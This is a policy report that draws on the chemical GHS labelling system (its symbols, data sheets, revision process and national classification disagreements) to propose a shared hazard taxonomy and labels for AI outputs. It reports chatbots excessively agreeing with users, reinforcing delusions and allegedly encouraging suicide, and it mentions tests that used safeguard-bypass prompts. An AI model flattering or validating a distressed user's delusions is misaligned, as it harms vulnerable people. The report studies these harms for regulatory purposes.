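| Mehrifar and colleagues | Flame and environment 88.2% each | Skin irritant 25% |

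The percentages are not directly comparable. The South African ones include partly correct answers, and the Tehran cleaners saw the meanings printed beside the signs, so their answers are closer to a measure of familiarity. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* (Sathar, Dalvie and Rother, 2016) gives stricter figures for South African workers, of whom 81% fully understood the skull and 61% the flame. More than half of the workers fully understood only three of the 12 symbols.

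Even so, the results fairly consistently show that people understand a picture of fire, but many don't understand an exclamation mark. In the EU survey, 63% had seen the exclamation mark, but more people took it for an environmental warning (31%) than gave the expected answer, skin irritation. The question was somewhat unfair, because the same symbol also appears on products that are harmful if swallowed. Only 20% remembered seeing the health hazard symbol, yet 69% chose one of its two accepted meanings, cancer or breathing problems.

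An earlier EU survey, in 2010, found that only 11% of respondents understood the exclamation mark. The European Commission's *Communication on the Safe Use of Chemicals* (2012) nevertheless recommended keeping the symbols, because people needed time to get used to them and changing one would have meant reopening negotiations at the UN. Six years later the figure was 17%, though part of the increase may have come from letting respondents choose more than one answer. A shared symbol is hard to withdraw, so negotiators should test any symbol for an AI label before adopting it.

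Symbols are only part of the difficulty. Fewer than half of the South African respondents had received any health and safety training in their current jobs, and only 34% had received training on labels. Ho (2024) describes many data sheets as dense and technical, which is hardest on workers who read poorly. The European Commission also reported that interviews with over 240 people suggested a picture of a flower or a child on packaging could override the warning. A chatbot's friendly, confident tone might similarly override a warning beside its answer.

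London and colleagues concluded that if people can't understand the labels, the GHS will help trade without making anyone much safer. That criticism may be too harsh for the flame and skull symbols, but it is fair for the rest.

### System cards as data sheets, grades as labels

The system card is the nearest thing AI has to a safety data sheet. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with a major model to describe the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards. A card can run to hundreds of pages, and the developer chooses most of the headings. A reader comparing two companies' results on self-harm may find them in different chapters, measured in different ways, or missing from one card with no explanation.

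In 2019, researchers at Google proposed a standard form, a short "model card" with nine sections. The EU's Code of Practice also includes a form, which covers a model's design, training data and energy use, among other things. It marks which items go to regulators and which go to companies that build on the model. Safety assessments go to regulators in a separate report. Neither form puts results for an agreed list of output hazards near the top, where a chemical data sheet lists the chemical's hazards.

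Some of the chemical headings would carry over easily:

| Data sheet heading | What an AI version could contain |
|---|---|
| Identification | Model version, settings, filters and test date |
| Hazards identification | Result in every category of the shared taxonomy |
| Accidental release measures | Whom to contact after a harmful output, and how to withdraw the system |
| Exposure controls | Safeguards that a company using the model must keep switched on |
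| Toxicological information | Number of prompts, languages, grading method and uncertainty |
| Regulatory information | Categories that each country has adopted |

The main benefit would come from the rule about empty headings. A developer that had not tested for fraud in Hindi would have to write "not tested" under that heading, and a bank in Delhi could then ask for the test before using the model.

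Developers would want exemptions for trade secrets. A sensible limit, based on the GHS, would let a company keep its training recipe secret but not its results. California's SB 53 already allows developers to redact trade secrets from the documents it requires, and generally makes them describe and justify what they removed. It also allows redactions for public safety, which are more important for AI than for chemicals. For example, publishing the exact prompt that produced a nerve-agent recipe would help other people get one, though a regulator should still be able to see the prompt.

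A benchmark grade, such as "Good" on AILuminate, is closer to a label. But an overall grade combines the categories, so a chatbot that did well on 11 of them and badly on self-harm could still get a respectable result. The GHS doesn't average hazards, so a product that is harmless to skin but lethal if swallowed carries a skull and crossbones and the word "Danger". An AI label based on the same principle would name the worst category first. AILuminate already grades each hazard separately, which provides the information needed for such a label.

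### Marks that state origin

The EU and China both require marks on AI-generated content, but for a different purpose. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply to new systems in August 2026, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market got a few extra months. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

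China's labelling measures and a mandatory technical standard have applied since 1 September 2025. The measures require a visible or audible label on many kinds of generated content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden label. Depending on what they find, they tell users that the content is, may be, or is suspected to be AI-generated. Like the GHS categories for carcinogens, these three grades reflect the strength of the evidence, but here the evidence is about who or what made the content.

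Neither mark indicates hazard. A mark is required on an AI-generated picture of a kitten but not on a bomb-making manual typed by a person. If a chatbot gave a correct dose of paracetamol in one answer and a fatal dose in another, both answers would carry the same mark. Knowing the origin helps when the danger is deception, as with a cloned voice asking for money, but the mark doesn't distinguish the fraudster's recording from an AI-narrated audiobook.

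### Who would read a hazard label

The GHS was written for several kinds of reader, including workers with data sheets, consumers with only a label, and firefighters, who need something they can recognise from a distance. For AI, the equivalent of the workplace is a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Its staff could use a full data sheet, while a person asking a chatbot about a rash would need at most a one-sentence warning.

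A warning also works only if the reader wants to avoid the harm. Most users would rather not receive or repeat bad medical advice or false statements about other people, but a warning about weapons can help someone who wants to cause harm. A poisoner would learn which system to use from a public label reading "Category 1, gives working instructions for nerve agents". Results like that should go to regulators and to the developer, who can stop the release.

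An AI system is also harder to label than a chemical because some of its outputs are more hazardous than others. Every spoonful from a well-mixed drum has much the same toxicity, so one label covers the whole drum. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one medical answer out of 1,000, a warning label on the chatbot is accurate but irrelevant to the other 999 answers, and users will probably stop noticing the label.

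Labelling each answer depends on software that can spot the dangerous ones. Suppose a checker catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Out of a million answers, 1,000 of them dangerous, it would flag 900 dangerous answers and 9,990 safe ones, so only about one warning in 12 would be correct. If a checker can reliably recognise something as serious as a nerve-agent recipe, the developer should block the recipe rather than label it.

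A factory may use one mixing vessel for many products, so a permanent label would soon be wrong. The United Nations text of the GHS lets authorities accept alternatives, such as a ticket that accompanies each batch, if they inform workers as well as a label would. An AI system could similarly have a data sheet for the companies that deploy it and short warnings on the kinds of answer where users can act on the warning. For example, a chatbot that states a dose could tell the user to check it against the packet.

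## Adding new hazards and revising old criteria

Changing any part of the GHS, from a cut-off value to a symbol, requires a decision by a UN sub-committee that normally meets in Geneva for about five days a year. The UN's Economic and Social Council created this Sub-Committee of Experts on the GHS in 1999 to maintain the system after the original negotiating bodies had finished. An AI taxonomy would also need a body to maintain it, and that body would probably need to act faster, because AI products and the ways people use them change within months.

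### The two-year cycle

The GHS Sub-Committee has 36 member countries, according to *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee Work, Updates (in General) and Latest Updates* (García Couto, 2025). Other countries, international organisations, industry associations and campaign groups can attend as observers. The transport experts, the OECD and the ILO still do much of the technical work.

At the end of each two-year period, the sub-committee agrees on a programme of work for the next. Informal working groups then draft proposals between sessions. Governments usually lead these groups, but Cefic, the European chemical industry association, led the one on example labels. According to the American Coatings Association, a proposal passes with a simple majority of the votes cast by country delegations. ICCA, the international chemical industry association, calls the process consensus-based, so delegations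 probably try to settle matters without a vote.

The amendments then go to a parent committee, which also oversees the transport rules. It meets for half a day at the end of the two years and formally endorses what its two sub-committees have agreed. It coordinates their work but does not revisit their technical decisions, so a country that lost an argument about aerosols cannot reopen it at this stage. Finally, the Economic and Social Council asks the UN secretariat to publish a new edition.

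Attendance is uneven. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) lists 11 members of the GHS sub-committee that took no part in 2023 or 2024, including Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Zambia. South Africa was the only African member that did take part. By contrast, 47 non-governmental organisations attended one or both of the committee's two sub-committees.

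The cycle also depends on the UN's finances. The Compliance Center's *UN Postpones the 49th Session of the GHS* (2025) reports that the UN moved the December 2025 session to July 2026 because a cash crisis had left it short of staff. This left the experts with three sessions in this period instead of four. OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard Notice of Public Meeting* (2026) lists the last one for 2 to 4 December 2026, and the parent committee was due to meet on the afternoon of 4 December. The draft amendments from July deal with explosives, chemicals with several physical hazards, and advice on skin contact with chemicals that ignite in air or react with water. CIRS Group mentions no new hazard class among them. The twelfth edition should follow in 2027.

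### What has changed since 2003

| Edition | Year | Main additions to the classes and categories |
|---|---|---|
| First revised | 2005 | Class for aspiration hazard, meaning liquids that injure the lungs if they enter the airways |
| Third | 2009 | Class for damage to the ozone layer; sub-categories for strong and weaker causes of allergy |
| Fourth | 2011 | Categories for chemically unstable gases and non-flammable aerosols |
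| Sixth | 2015 | Class for desensitised explosives; category for gases that ignite in air |
| Eighth | 2019 | Three categories for chemicals under pressure |
| Eleventh | 2025 | Category for contributing to global warming |

Most of the new entries concern physical hazards, and a laboratory test can usually determine whether a chemical has one. The sub-committee has not added a class of health hazard since 2005.

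The sub-committee has also revised old criteria. The higher limit for toxic gases dates from its twelfth session, in 2006, when it adopted new Category 4 limits that the United States had proposed on behalf of a small drafting group. OECD experts had by then restarted work on separating strong causes of allergy from weak ones, according to the United Nations report on that session. The sub-committee kept the item on its programme, and sub-categories for the two appeared in the 2009 edition. Unfinished work can therefore wait for a later edition without delaying the rest.

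### The global warming category

In December 2022 the sub-committee added to its programme an item on gases covered by "the Montreal Protocol and other conventions". The protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since a 2016 amendment it has also covered hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate.

Austria, Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU submitted a proposal for the July 2023 session, according to the United Nations' *Provisional agenda for the forty-fourth session* (2023). CIRS Group's *Proposal to Add New GHS Category* describes a single category that would cover any substance listed in the treaty's annexes with a global warming potential, and any mixture containing at least 0.1% of such a substance.

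The difficult question was which gases to cover. HFC-134a, a refrigerant used in car air conditioning, has a listed warming potential of 1,430, meaning that a kilogram warms the climate about 1,430 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide over a century. The treaty does not cover methane, carbon dioxide or sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas used in electrical equipment that is more than ten times as potent as HFC-134a. Leaving these gases out would be hard to justify if the classification were based only on warming, but including them could have put a climate warning on natural gas, which is mostly methane.

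The United Nations' *Provisional agenda for the forty-fifth session* (2023) records that the sub-committee adopted the narrow version at the July session and began separate work on other substances. The sub-committee also renamed the ozone class "hazardous to the atmospheric system", which leaves room for later additions. The work on other substances was still on the programme for 2025 and 2026.

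The parent committee adopted the amendments in December 2024, and the eleventh edition went online in September 2025. The experts had settled the text at the first session that considered the proposal, but it did not appear in an official edition for another 26 months.

Borrowing the treaty's list saved time because governments had already agreed on the substances and their warming potentials. Negotiators of an AI taxonomy could do the same for part of the weapons class, by defining the most severe category to include instructions for making any agent on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. But a borrowed list can be out of date. The convention's parties added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, the year after the Salisbury poisoning. The taxonomy would also need a general criterion for agents not yet on any list.

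### Guidance without a category

Some hazards don't fit the classification scheme but are too serious to ignore. The GHS covers these in Annex 11, which gives guidance on recognising a hazard without assigning it a category, signal word or pictogram. The eighth edition introduced the annex with a chapter on dust explosions, and the eleventh added simple asphyxiants such as nitrogen.

Dust is hard to assign to a hazard category because the danger depends on particle size, the amount in the air and a source of ignition, as well as on the substance itself. A bag of flour on a shelf is harmless, but a fine cloud of flour in a mill can explode. The US workplace rule already covered both hazards as national additions. The annex gives other countries common advice without obliging them to adopt the American rule.

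Many AI outputs are more like flour than acetone, in that they are hazardous only in certain circumstances. Advice to give someone a clock could go in such an annex, with a note on where the gift causes offence and how to test for it, without any country having to accept it as a hazard class.

### The EU's new classes of 2023

The EU added hazard classes for hormone-disrupting chemicals without waiting for the UN to do so. The European Commission adopted the new classes on 19 December 2022, and they entered into force in April 2023. They cover chemicals that disrupt hormones in people or in wildlife, and persistent chemicals that either build up in living things or move easily into water supplies. HBW Insight's *EU Reg Consultant On CLP Revisions* quotes a consultant whose advice to companies included lobbying against the changes.

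The main objection was procedural. ICCA (2022) complained that the EU took the classes to the UN sub-committee only when they were nearly finished. ICCA wanted proposals to go to the sub-committee first and warned of a long period in which the EU and other GHS countries would use different criteria. It also pointed out that other EU product laws refer to the classification rules, so a new class could automatically restrict what companies may sell.

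ICCA's members would bear the costs, but its point about automatic effects applies to any classification that other laws cite. ICCA's procedural argument is weaker, because the GHS lets authorities add hazards that the system does not cover. Waiting would also have meant a long delay. In July 2023 the sub-committee considered asking the OECD to study hormone disruption. In May 2026 a UN working group was still at the stage of "gap analysis", according to *Closing the EDC in GHS Gap* (2026), an account of that month's meeting by the environmental group HEJSupport.

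The working group is checking whether existing hazard classes already cover hormone-disrupting chemicals. Some of these chemicals may also harm reproduction, in which case they already carry a serious warning. The EU and the United States are each classifying a sample of substances, and the EU is drawing its sample from a set of more than 600. The Dutch experts leading the work want to avoid including too many substances that already have severe classifications. Participants from the United States, Canada and ICCA questioned how the experts would choose the sample, and some stressed that it was important to include such substances.

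The choice of sample could decide the result, because a sample with few known reproductive toxicants will tend to show a gap in the GHS, while one with many will tend to show that the existing classes suffice. Negotiators of an AI hazard taxonomy would face the same problem when testing whether a proposed hazard is really new, and should agree on the sample before anyone grades it.

If the analysis finds a gap, the sub-committee could take up the work in 2027 and 2028, so a shared class is unlikely before 2029. Meanwhile, WHO's *Evidence mounts that exposure to hormone-disrupting chemicals starts before birth* (2026) announced a joint UN review that found stronger and broader evidence of harm than the previous review in 2012. The EU's rules are already taking effect. The deadline for substances already on the market passed on 1 November, after *New CLP Hazard Classes* (Palermo, 2026) warned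 companies in September that it was approaching.

### How AI taxonomies have changed

AI taxonomies change faster than the GHS, but their owners decide when and how.

| Taxonomy | Who revises it | Versions | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | MLCommons and its working groups | Trial in April 2024, 1.0 in December 2024, 1.1 in early 2025 | From 13 categories to 12, then French added |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Chinese cybersecurity standards committee | 1.0 in September 2024, 2.0 in September 2025 | From a list of risks to guidance for a system's life cycle |
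| MIT AI Risk Repository | MIT researchers | Several since August 2024 | From 777 entries to 1,725 |

The trial version of AILuminate had 13 categories, including one for elections, but MLCommons tested only seven of them. By version 1.0, MLCommons had removed the elections category. No other body had a say in the change, so an evaluator who had adopted the trial list would have had to decide alone what to do with that category.

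The MIT repository's categories have changed little, although its entries have more than doubled. It has kept the same seven main domains, and its sub-domains have risen only from 23 to 24, with the addition of risks from several AI agents interacting. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, which describes the three outside taxonomies that contributors apply to its incidents, still gives the number of sub-domains as 23.

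China's list of 31 risks also changed little when it became a national standard. In both cases, most changes were below the main headings or in related documents.

### Chatbots that reinforce delusions

A chatbot's agreement with a user who is losing touch with reality has been the slowest harm to enter these lists. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him signals through the lights, and it might help him decode them over several weeks. None of its replies has to contain an insult, a crime or a false claim about a real person.

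Reports of such conversations spread in 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and in August the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, those percentages equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI was estimating how many users were in difficulty, not how many replies were harmful, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse.

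Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Their complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and that it assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young users. The courts have not yet tested the allegations, but regulators do not need a verdict to decide that the hazard should be defined.

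Suicide and self-harm already had a category. Delusions fit the existing lists less well. AILuminate's self-harm category would cover the case of the man and his neighbours only if the chatbot also encouraged him to hurt himself. NIST's profile comes closer, with a category that includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement. The OECD's reporting framework and MIT's incident tracker both have a category for psychological harm, which records what happened to the user but not what the chatbot did wrong.

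OpenAI acted sooner than the groups that maintain the shared taxonomies. When it published its estimates, it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. Other developers may define these hazards differently, and their results would then not be comparable with OpenAI's.

A common definition would be hard to write because the violation can depend on a whole conversation, whereas AILuminate mostly grades single responses. A usable test might simulate a 30-message conversation and count a violation if the chatbot endorses a belief that clinicians have marked in advance as delusional, or encourages the user to act on it. The test would also need matching conversations with novelists, religious believers and people whose neighbours really are harassing them, so that a chatbot couldn't pass by treating every unusual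 statement as a sign of illness.

### What incident reports can reveal

A custodian could use reports of both AI incidents and AI hazards to decide when to revise a taxonomy. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury or a violation of rights, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The second term is confusing for anyone used to chemicals, where a hazard is an intrinsic property, because the OECD's meaning is closer to a near miss.

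If reports from several countries use the "other" option in the OECD's reporting form to describe the same thing, the list is probably missing a category. The custodian should keep the original descriptions so that people can recode old incidents when the categories change.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared AI incidents with the risks that developers and researchers had expected. They collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found sections on risk in only 64,116. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the site's template unfilled. They used a language model to extract and sort the risks from the remaining sections, then did the same for 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They used the MIT repository for researchers' views.

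| Kind of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' list | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Bias and technical failures together accounted for 81% of developers' mentions but 51% of incidents. Developers can see technical failures while building a model more easily than they can foresee what a fraudster will do with it.

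These shares are rough. The incidents come from news reports, which are more likely to cover a deepfake of a politician than a slow loss of privacy, and the language model's labels matched those of human coders for about 83% of the risks in the MIT repository. Many of the cards came from people who had adapted someone else's model, so the results provide little evidence about the largest companies. They are still good evidence that developers drawing up a list on their own would give fraud too little attention.

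The reports of delusions also show the limits of incident data. Delusions would probably fall under over-reliance, which made up 2% of incidents in January 2025, months before the reports began to spread. A custodian who ranked hazards by incident count would have put over-reliance near the bottom, although researchers had given it more weight. With weapons, waiting for incidents would be even worse, because the first one might kill thousands of people. A custodian should therefore accept proposals based on research or testing as well as on reported harm.

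### A taxonomy that changes at two speeds

The MIT repository's history suggests a design for a shared taxonomy, in which the main headings stay still while the entries beneath them change. It could have three parts:

- **Hazard classes**, such as fraud or self-harm, which governments revise every two years, as they do the GHS.
- **Sub-categories** within a class, which a technical working group may add or amend every six months without changing the boundary of the class.
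- **A provisional list** of possible new hazards, each with a working definition and a test but no grade. An entry lapses after two years unless governments adopt it.

A new hazard is easy to add when it fits an existing class. Suppose criminals start using a chatbot to phone people in the cloned voice of a relative who needs bail money. Fraud is already a class, so the working group could add a sub-category for voice cloning at its next meeting, and evaluators in every country that had adopted the class could use it.

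Delusions are a harder case. If a GHS-style cycle had begun in January 2025, governments would have set their work programme before most of the reports of delusions appeared. Unless they reopened it, they would have started work on the hazard in 2027 and published a definition in 2029. Under the faster design, the hazard could have joined the provisional list in January 2026, nine months before the eight states sued. Evaluators would have had time to test whether clinicians could agree on what counted as a violation, and governments would have had to adopt or drop the entry by January 2028.

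The working group could add delusions more quickly as a sub-category of self-harm, but this would distort the results. Suppose a chatbot gives ten forbidden responses to 1,000 self-harm prompts, a violation rate of 1%. The group adds 200 conversations about delusions, and the chatbot fails 30 of them. Its rate for the class rises to 40 out of 1,200, or 3.3%, although the chatbot has not changed. Under the rules above, the group could not make this change, because the old boundary of self-harm did not include delusions. Even a permitted sub-category should have its own score until the next revision of the classes.

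A fast process can also be abused. A government could propose "rumours about officials" as a sub-category of fraud and hope that few people notice. Any participating government should therefore be able to object within, say, 60 days and send the proposal to the two-year process. This would delay some useful changes, but only those that a government disputes.

The provisional list would need to avoid the automatic effects that worried ICCA. If a national law banned systems that failed "any hazard in the taxonomy", a product could be taken off the market because of an untested definition. Governments could prevent this by agreeing that laws may refer only to the adopted classes. Developers might still train their systems to refuse anything on the provisional list, so each entry should include, from the start, a test of whether systems still answer harmless requests.

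## Whether shared criteria produce the same classification

A common criterion has no effect until governments put it into law and classifiers apply it in the same way. By 2017 about a third of countries had written the GHS into law. These countries' official classifications of the same substance often differ.

### Adoption since the 2008 target

At the Johannesburg summit in 2002, governments agreed to encourage one another to adopt the GHS, aiming to have it fully operational by 2008. Persson, Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and colleagues (2017), in *The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals*, checked which countries had put it into law by 1 April 2017. They found GHS laws covering workplaces, farming and consumer products in 50 countries, laws covering only some of these in 15, and no GHS law in 128. They classed the United States, Canada and Japan as partial adopters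 because those countries' laws covered only workplaces, and they did not count South Africa's standard because it was voluntary.

Later totals are higher but hard to compare. Cefic's *Overview of GHS implementations 2019* (2020) covers 79 countries or regions. The UN's 2025 figure of over 70 includes countries still working on adoption. 3E, a compliance company, gives "80+" on an undated page titled *We help you comply with different national GHS implementations*. None of these figures is evidence that even half the world's countries have adopted the system.

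Persson and colleagues also tested which characteristics of countries predicted adoption. The strongest predictor was government effectiveness, an index based on perceptions of the civil service and public policy. With the other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with about 13 times the odds of adoption. Involvement in international politics, ratification of ILO safety conventions and dependence on trade also predicted adoption. National income did not help predict it once the model included the other factors, though rich countries also tend to have effective governments.

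Support for chemical safety in principle poorly predicted whether a country would adopt the GHS. Of the 147 countries with the highest score for joining chemicals agreements, only 37% had adopted it. Barbados approved a detailed plan in 2013 but carried out little of it because money, staff and political attention went elsewhere. Zambia, a poorer country, passed a law after years of help from the UN and foreign donors. The model predicted that India, whose resolution had started the negotiations in 1989, would have adopted the GHS, but India had not.

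The EU's 28 members at the time made up more than half of the full adopters, and they all followed one EU law. Because their adoptions were not separate decisions, the model probably makes the link with government effectiveness look more certain than it is.

### Countries on different editions

Adopters of the GHS use different editions. The American workplace rule of 2012 followed the third edition. The ninth had already appeared by December 2021, when the United States was still consulting on a move to the seventh, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on the Globally Harmonized System* (2022). The United States finalized its update in 2024. H2 Compliance's *Globally Harmonised System (GHS) by Country* lists South Korea on the fourth edition and New Zealand and Brazil on the seventh.

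The edition matters most for hazards that the UN added or redefined. For example, non-flammable aerosols have had their own category since the fourth edition, but the American rule did not add one until its 2024 update. So a can of compressed-air duster could be classified differently in two countries that had both adopted the GHS.

Regulators within one country can also use different editions of the GHS. *Study on applying to Hazard Classification Criteria of Chemicals* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2020) reports that South Korean ministries adopted different editions for the chemicals they regulated and interpreted some categories differently. The government published a proposed common standard in 2019, 13 years after it began introducing the GHS.

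### Official classifications of the same substances

Several studies have compared the lists that governments publish. *Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System* (Yazid, Goh and Mokhtar, 2020) compares how Malaysia's list of 229 chemicals and the lists of the EU, Japan and New Zealand classify those chemicals for cancer, genetic damage and harm to reproduction. *Observations* (Susa-Anderson, 2017), a presentation from the chemical data company ChemADVISOR, compares the carcinogens on the EU and Japanese lists. Lee and colleagues compared the classifications of 604 substances that two South Korean agencies and the EU had all classified. *Developments in the GHS Global List Project* (Baird, 2017), a presentation by a lawyer at the US Department of Labor, reports a comparison of Japan's list with the opinions of an EU expert committee.

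| Study | Hazards compared | Substances | Same result on every list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazid and colleagues, four lists | Genetic damage | 146 | 66% |
| Yazid and colleagues, four lists | Cancer | 143 | 54% |
| Yazid and colleagues, four lists | Harm to reproduction | 145 | 37% |
| Susa-Anderson, two lists | Cancer, where both lists named a carcinogen | 240 | 57% |
| Lee and colleagues, three lists | All | 604 | 1.5% |
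| Baird, two lists | All | 89 | None |

Agreement looks very low in the last two rows, partly because a substance counts as a match only if the lists agree on every one of its hazards. If two agencies had an independent 50% chance of agreeing on each of five hazards, they would agree on all five only about 3% of the time.

The 54% figure for cancer overstates agreement, however. Yazid and colleagues counted it as a match when no list classified a chemical as a carcinogen, and they treated a chemical missing from a list as unclassified. Such cases make up 58 of the 77 matches. In the 89 other cases, at least one list classified the chemical as a carcinogen, and all four lists gave the same category in only 19 of them (21%).

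The comparison between the EU and Japan has a similar gap. It leaves out 135 substances that appeared on both lists but were classified as carcinogens on only one. Including them would reduce the agreement from 57% to 36%, although some may lack a cancer classification on the other list because nobody had assessed them for it.

Agreement is higher where a measurement determines the category. In the South Korean study, the three lists matched for 71% of flammable liquids and 88% of gases under pressure. For acute toxicity by mouth, which also has numerical cut-offs, they matched for only 45%, because classifiers could choose between several animal studies. The lists matched for 7% of substances that cause drowsiness or dizziness after a single exposure, a category that depends heavily on expert judgement.

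Malaysia and the EU agreed on at least 98% of chemicals for each of the three hazards, whereas Malaysia and Japan agreed on 46% to 75%. Yazid and colleagues suggest that Malaysia, with limited technical resources, drew on other lists. If so, its high agreement with the EU reflects copying, and we can infer little from it about whether two authorities would reach the same result independently.

Companies also disagree. Where the EU has no binding classification for a hazard, manufacturers and importers classify the substance themselves and report the result to a public inventory, which can list several classifications for one substance. EU law requires these companies to make every effort to agree, and under a 2024 amendment, a company whose classification is milder than the most severe one in the inventory must explain why.

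Some companies have little expertise in classification. Lee and colleagues interviewed eight firms in South Korea, four of which mixed purchased chemicals into products. Three of those four made their own classifications instead of using their suppliers', generally relying on engineers who had no specialist to consult.

### Why the results differ

Different evidence may be the most common reason that authorities following the same criterion disagree. For dicyclopentadiene, a chemical used to make resins, Japan relied on rat studies with LD50 values from 346.5 to 590 mg/kg and chose Category 4 for acute toxicity by mouth. An international group relied on a mouse study and chose Category 3. According to Susa-Anderson, New Zealand classified the same chemical as an eye irritant because an anonymous source called it "irritating". The international group found the evidence too weak.

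Classifications can also differ depending on when they were made. Japan's list includes classifications made under several versions of its government guidance, and NITE, the agency that publishes the list, warns that the information sources and criteria for judgement can vary with the version.

Experts can also read the same evidence differently. The boundary between suspected and presumed carcinogens depends on how convincing the animal studies are. Of the 104 carcinogens that the EU and Japan graded differently, 95 were on opposite sides of that boundary. The EU was stricter in 65 of these cases and Japan in 30, so neither was consistently more cautious.

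Other differences come from choices the GHS allows. A mouse study of dibutyl phthalate, a plasticiser, gave an LD50 of 4,840 mg/kg, which falls in Category 5. New Zealand put the chemical in that category, but the international group, with the United States leading the work on this chemical, had the same study and left it unclassified. Susa-Anderson thinks the Americans mistakenly applied their own rule, which omits Category 5.

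The double thresholds for mixtures have the same effect on products. A glue with 0.5% of a suspected carcinogen is classified as a Category 2 carcinogen under the American workplace rule, which uses the lower threshold, but not in the EU, even if both classifiers have the same data and interpret it the same way.

These causes need different remedies because a company can predict differences in thresholds or adopted categories by reading the two laws, but it cannot predict which mouse study a foreign regulator will trust.

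### The proposal for one global list

One response would be to classify each substance once, for everybody. UNITAR raised the idea at the UN sub-committee in 2008, after finding that four lists classified the solvent toluene differently. A survey reported by the United Nations (2010) found general support among governments and industry for a non-binding list focused on widely traded and especially dangerous substances. The sub-committee then agreed on the principles that the data should be public, interested parties should be able to comment, and the list should cover every hazard of each substance.

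To find out how much work this would take, the OECD coordinated a trial with three chemicals, described in its *Report on the Pilot Project on Assessing the Potential Development* (2016). The European Chemicals Agency, Russia and the United States each sponsored one chemical. Each sponsor collected the studies and drafted a classification, other participants commented in writing, and the sponsor replied to every comment. The participants settled the remaining issues in one or two teleconferences.

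They reached agreement on all three chemicals in 18 to 20 months, including the time spent designing a template. The sponsors worked an average of 38 days on each chemical, and each reviewer added about five days. Dicyclopentadiene alone received 217 comments.

Experts argued about both evidence and wording. They disagreed over whether dimethyltin dichloride was a suspected or a presumed cause of harm to unborn children, and settled on "suspected". They also debated whether its label should mention the immune system, which the public would understand, or only the thymus, the organ they had agreed was damaged.

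The trial showed that experts can agree if they share the same file and have to answer one another, but this takes a lot of work. The EU's list had 4,251 entries when Yazid and colleagues used it. At 38 days per entry, sponsors would need about 160,000 working days to produce a list of that length, not counting reviewers' time or updates.

Cost was one obstacle, and disagreement among delegations was another. Many wanted to begin work in July 2017, but a few, mainly the European Commission, urged caution, and the sub-committee reached no consensus (Baird). The Commission did not want a global process running alongside the EU's established one. Others worried that even a non-binding list could affect domestic legal obligations. One of the three trial results already implied a different packing group for transport.

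Canada and the United States presented early results from another survey of national lists in December 2021. No one had submitted a document on the subject when the United Nations issued its agenda for the December 2023 session. Slides from the United Nations (2025) still list the item on the work programme, 17 years after UNITAR first raised it.

South Korea did better with a narrower project. From 2011 its safety agency compared its classifications with those of other government bodies and reviewed the differences, a few dozen chemicals at a time. Agreement on health and environmental hazards for 20 chemicals rose from 30.5% to 74.6% in 2012, according to Lee and colleagues. In 2016 a review of 69 chemicals raised it from 53.6% to 83%. After a 2014 review of 34 chemicals, however, the agencies agreed on the cancer classification of only about a fifth.

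### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

Government AI institutes have begun to test whether they can get the same results from the same system. Their forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), ran a first exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024. The exercise mostly covered general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages.

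The second exercise, in early 2025, came closer to testing shared hazard categories. Singapore led it, with participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both a language model and human reviewers graded the responses.

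The models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and so did the automatic grader's reliability compared with the human reviewers. A higher violation rate in Telugu than in English could therefore mean that the chatbot was less safe in Telugu, that the grader was less reliable in Telugu, or both. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, more thorough testing of automatic graders' instructions, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

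These recommendations suggest that agreeing on five category names was easier than applying them consistently. The exercise could not show how closely two institutes would agree on the same response, because reviewers mostly worked in different languages. Several institutes would have to grade the same set of responses independently to measure this, as the chemical studies in effect did with substances.

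A third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants had little experience of testing agents, so they concentrated on problems of method. An agent's run can include dozens of steps, so graders also have to decide which step, if any, was the violation.

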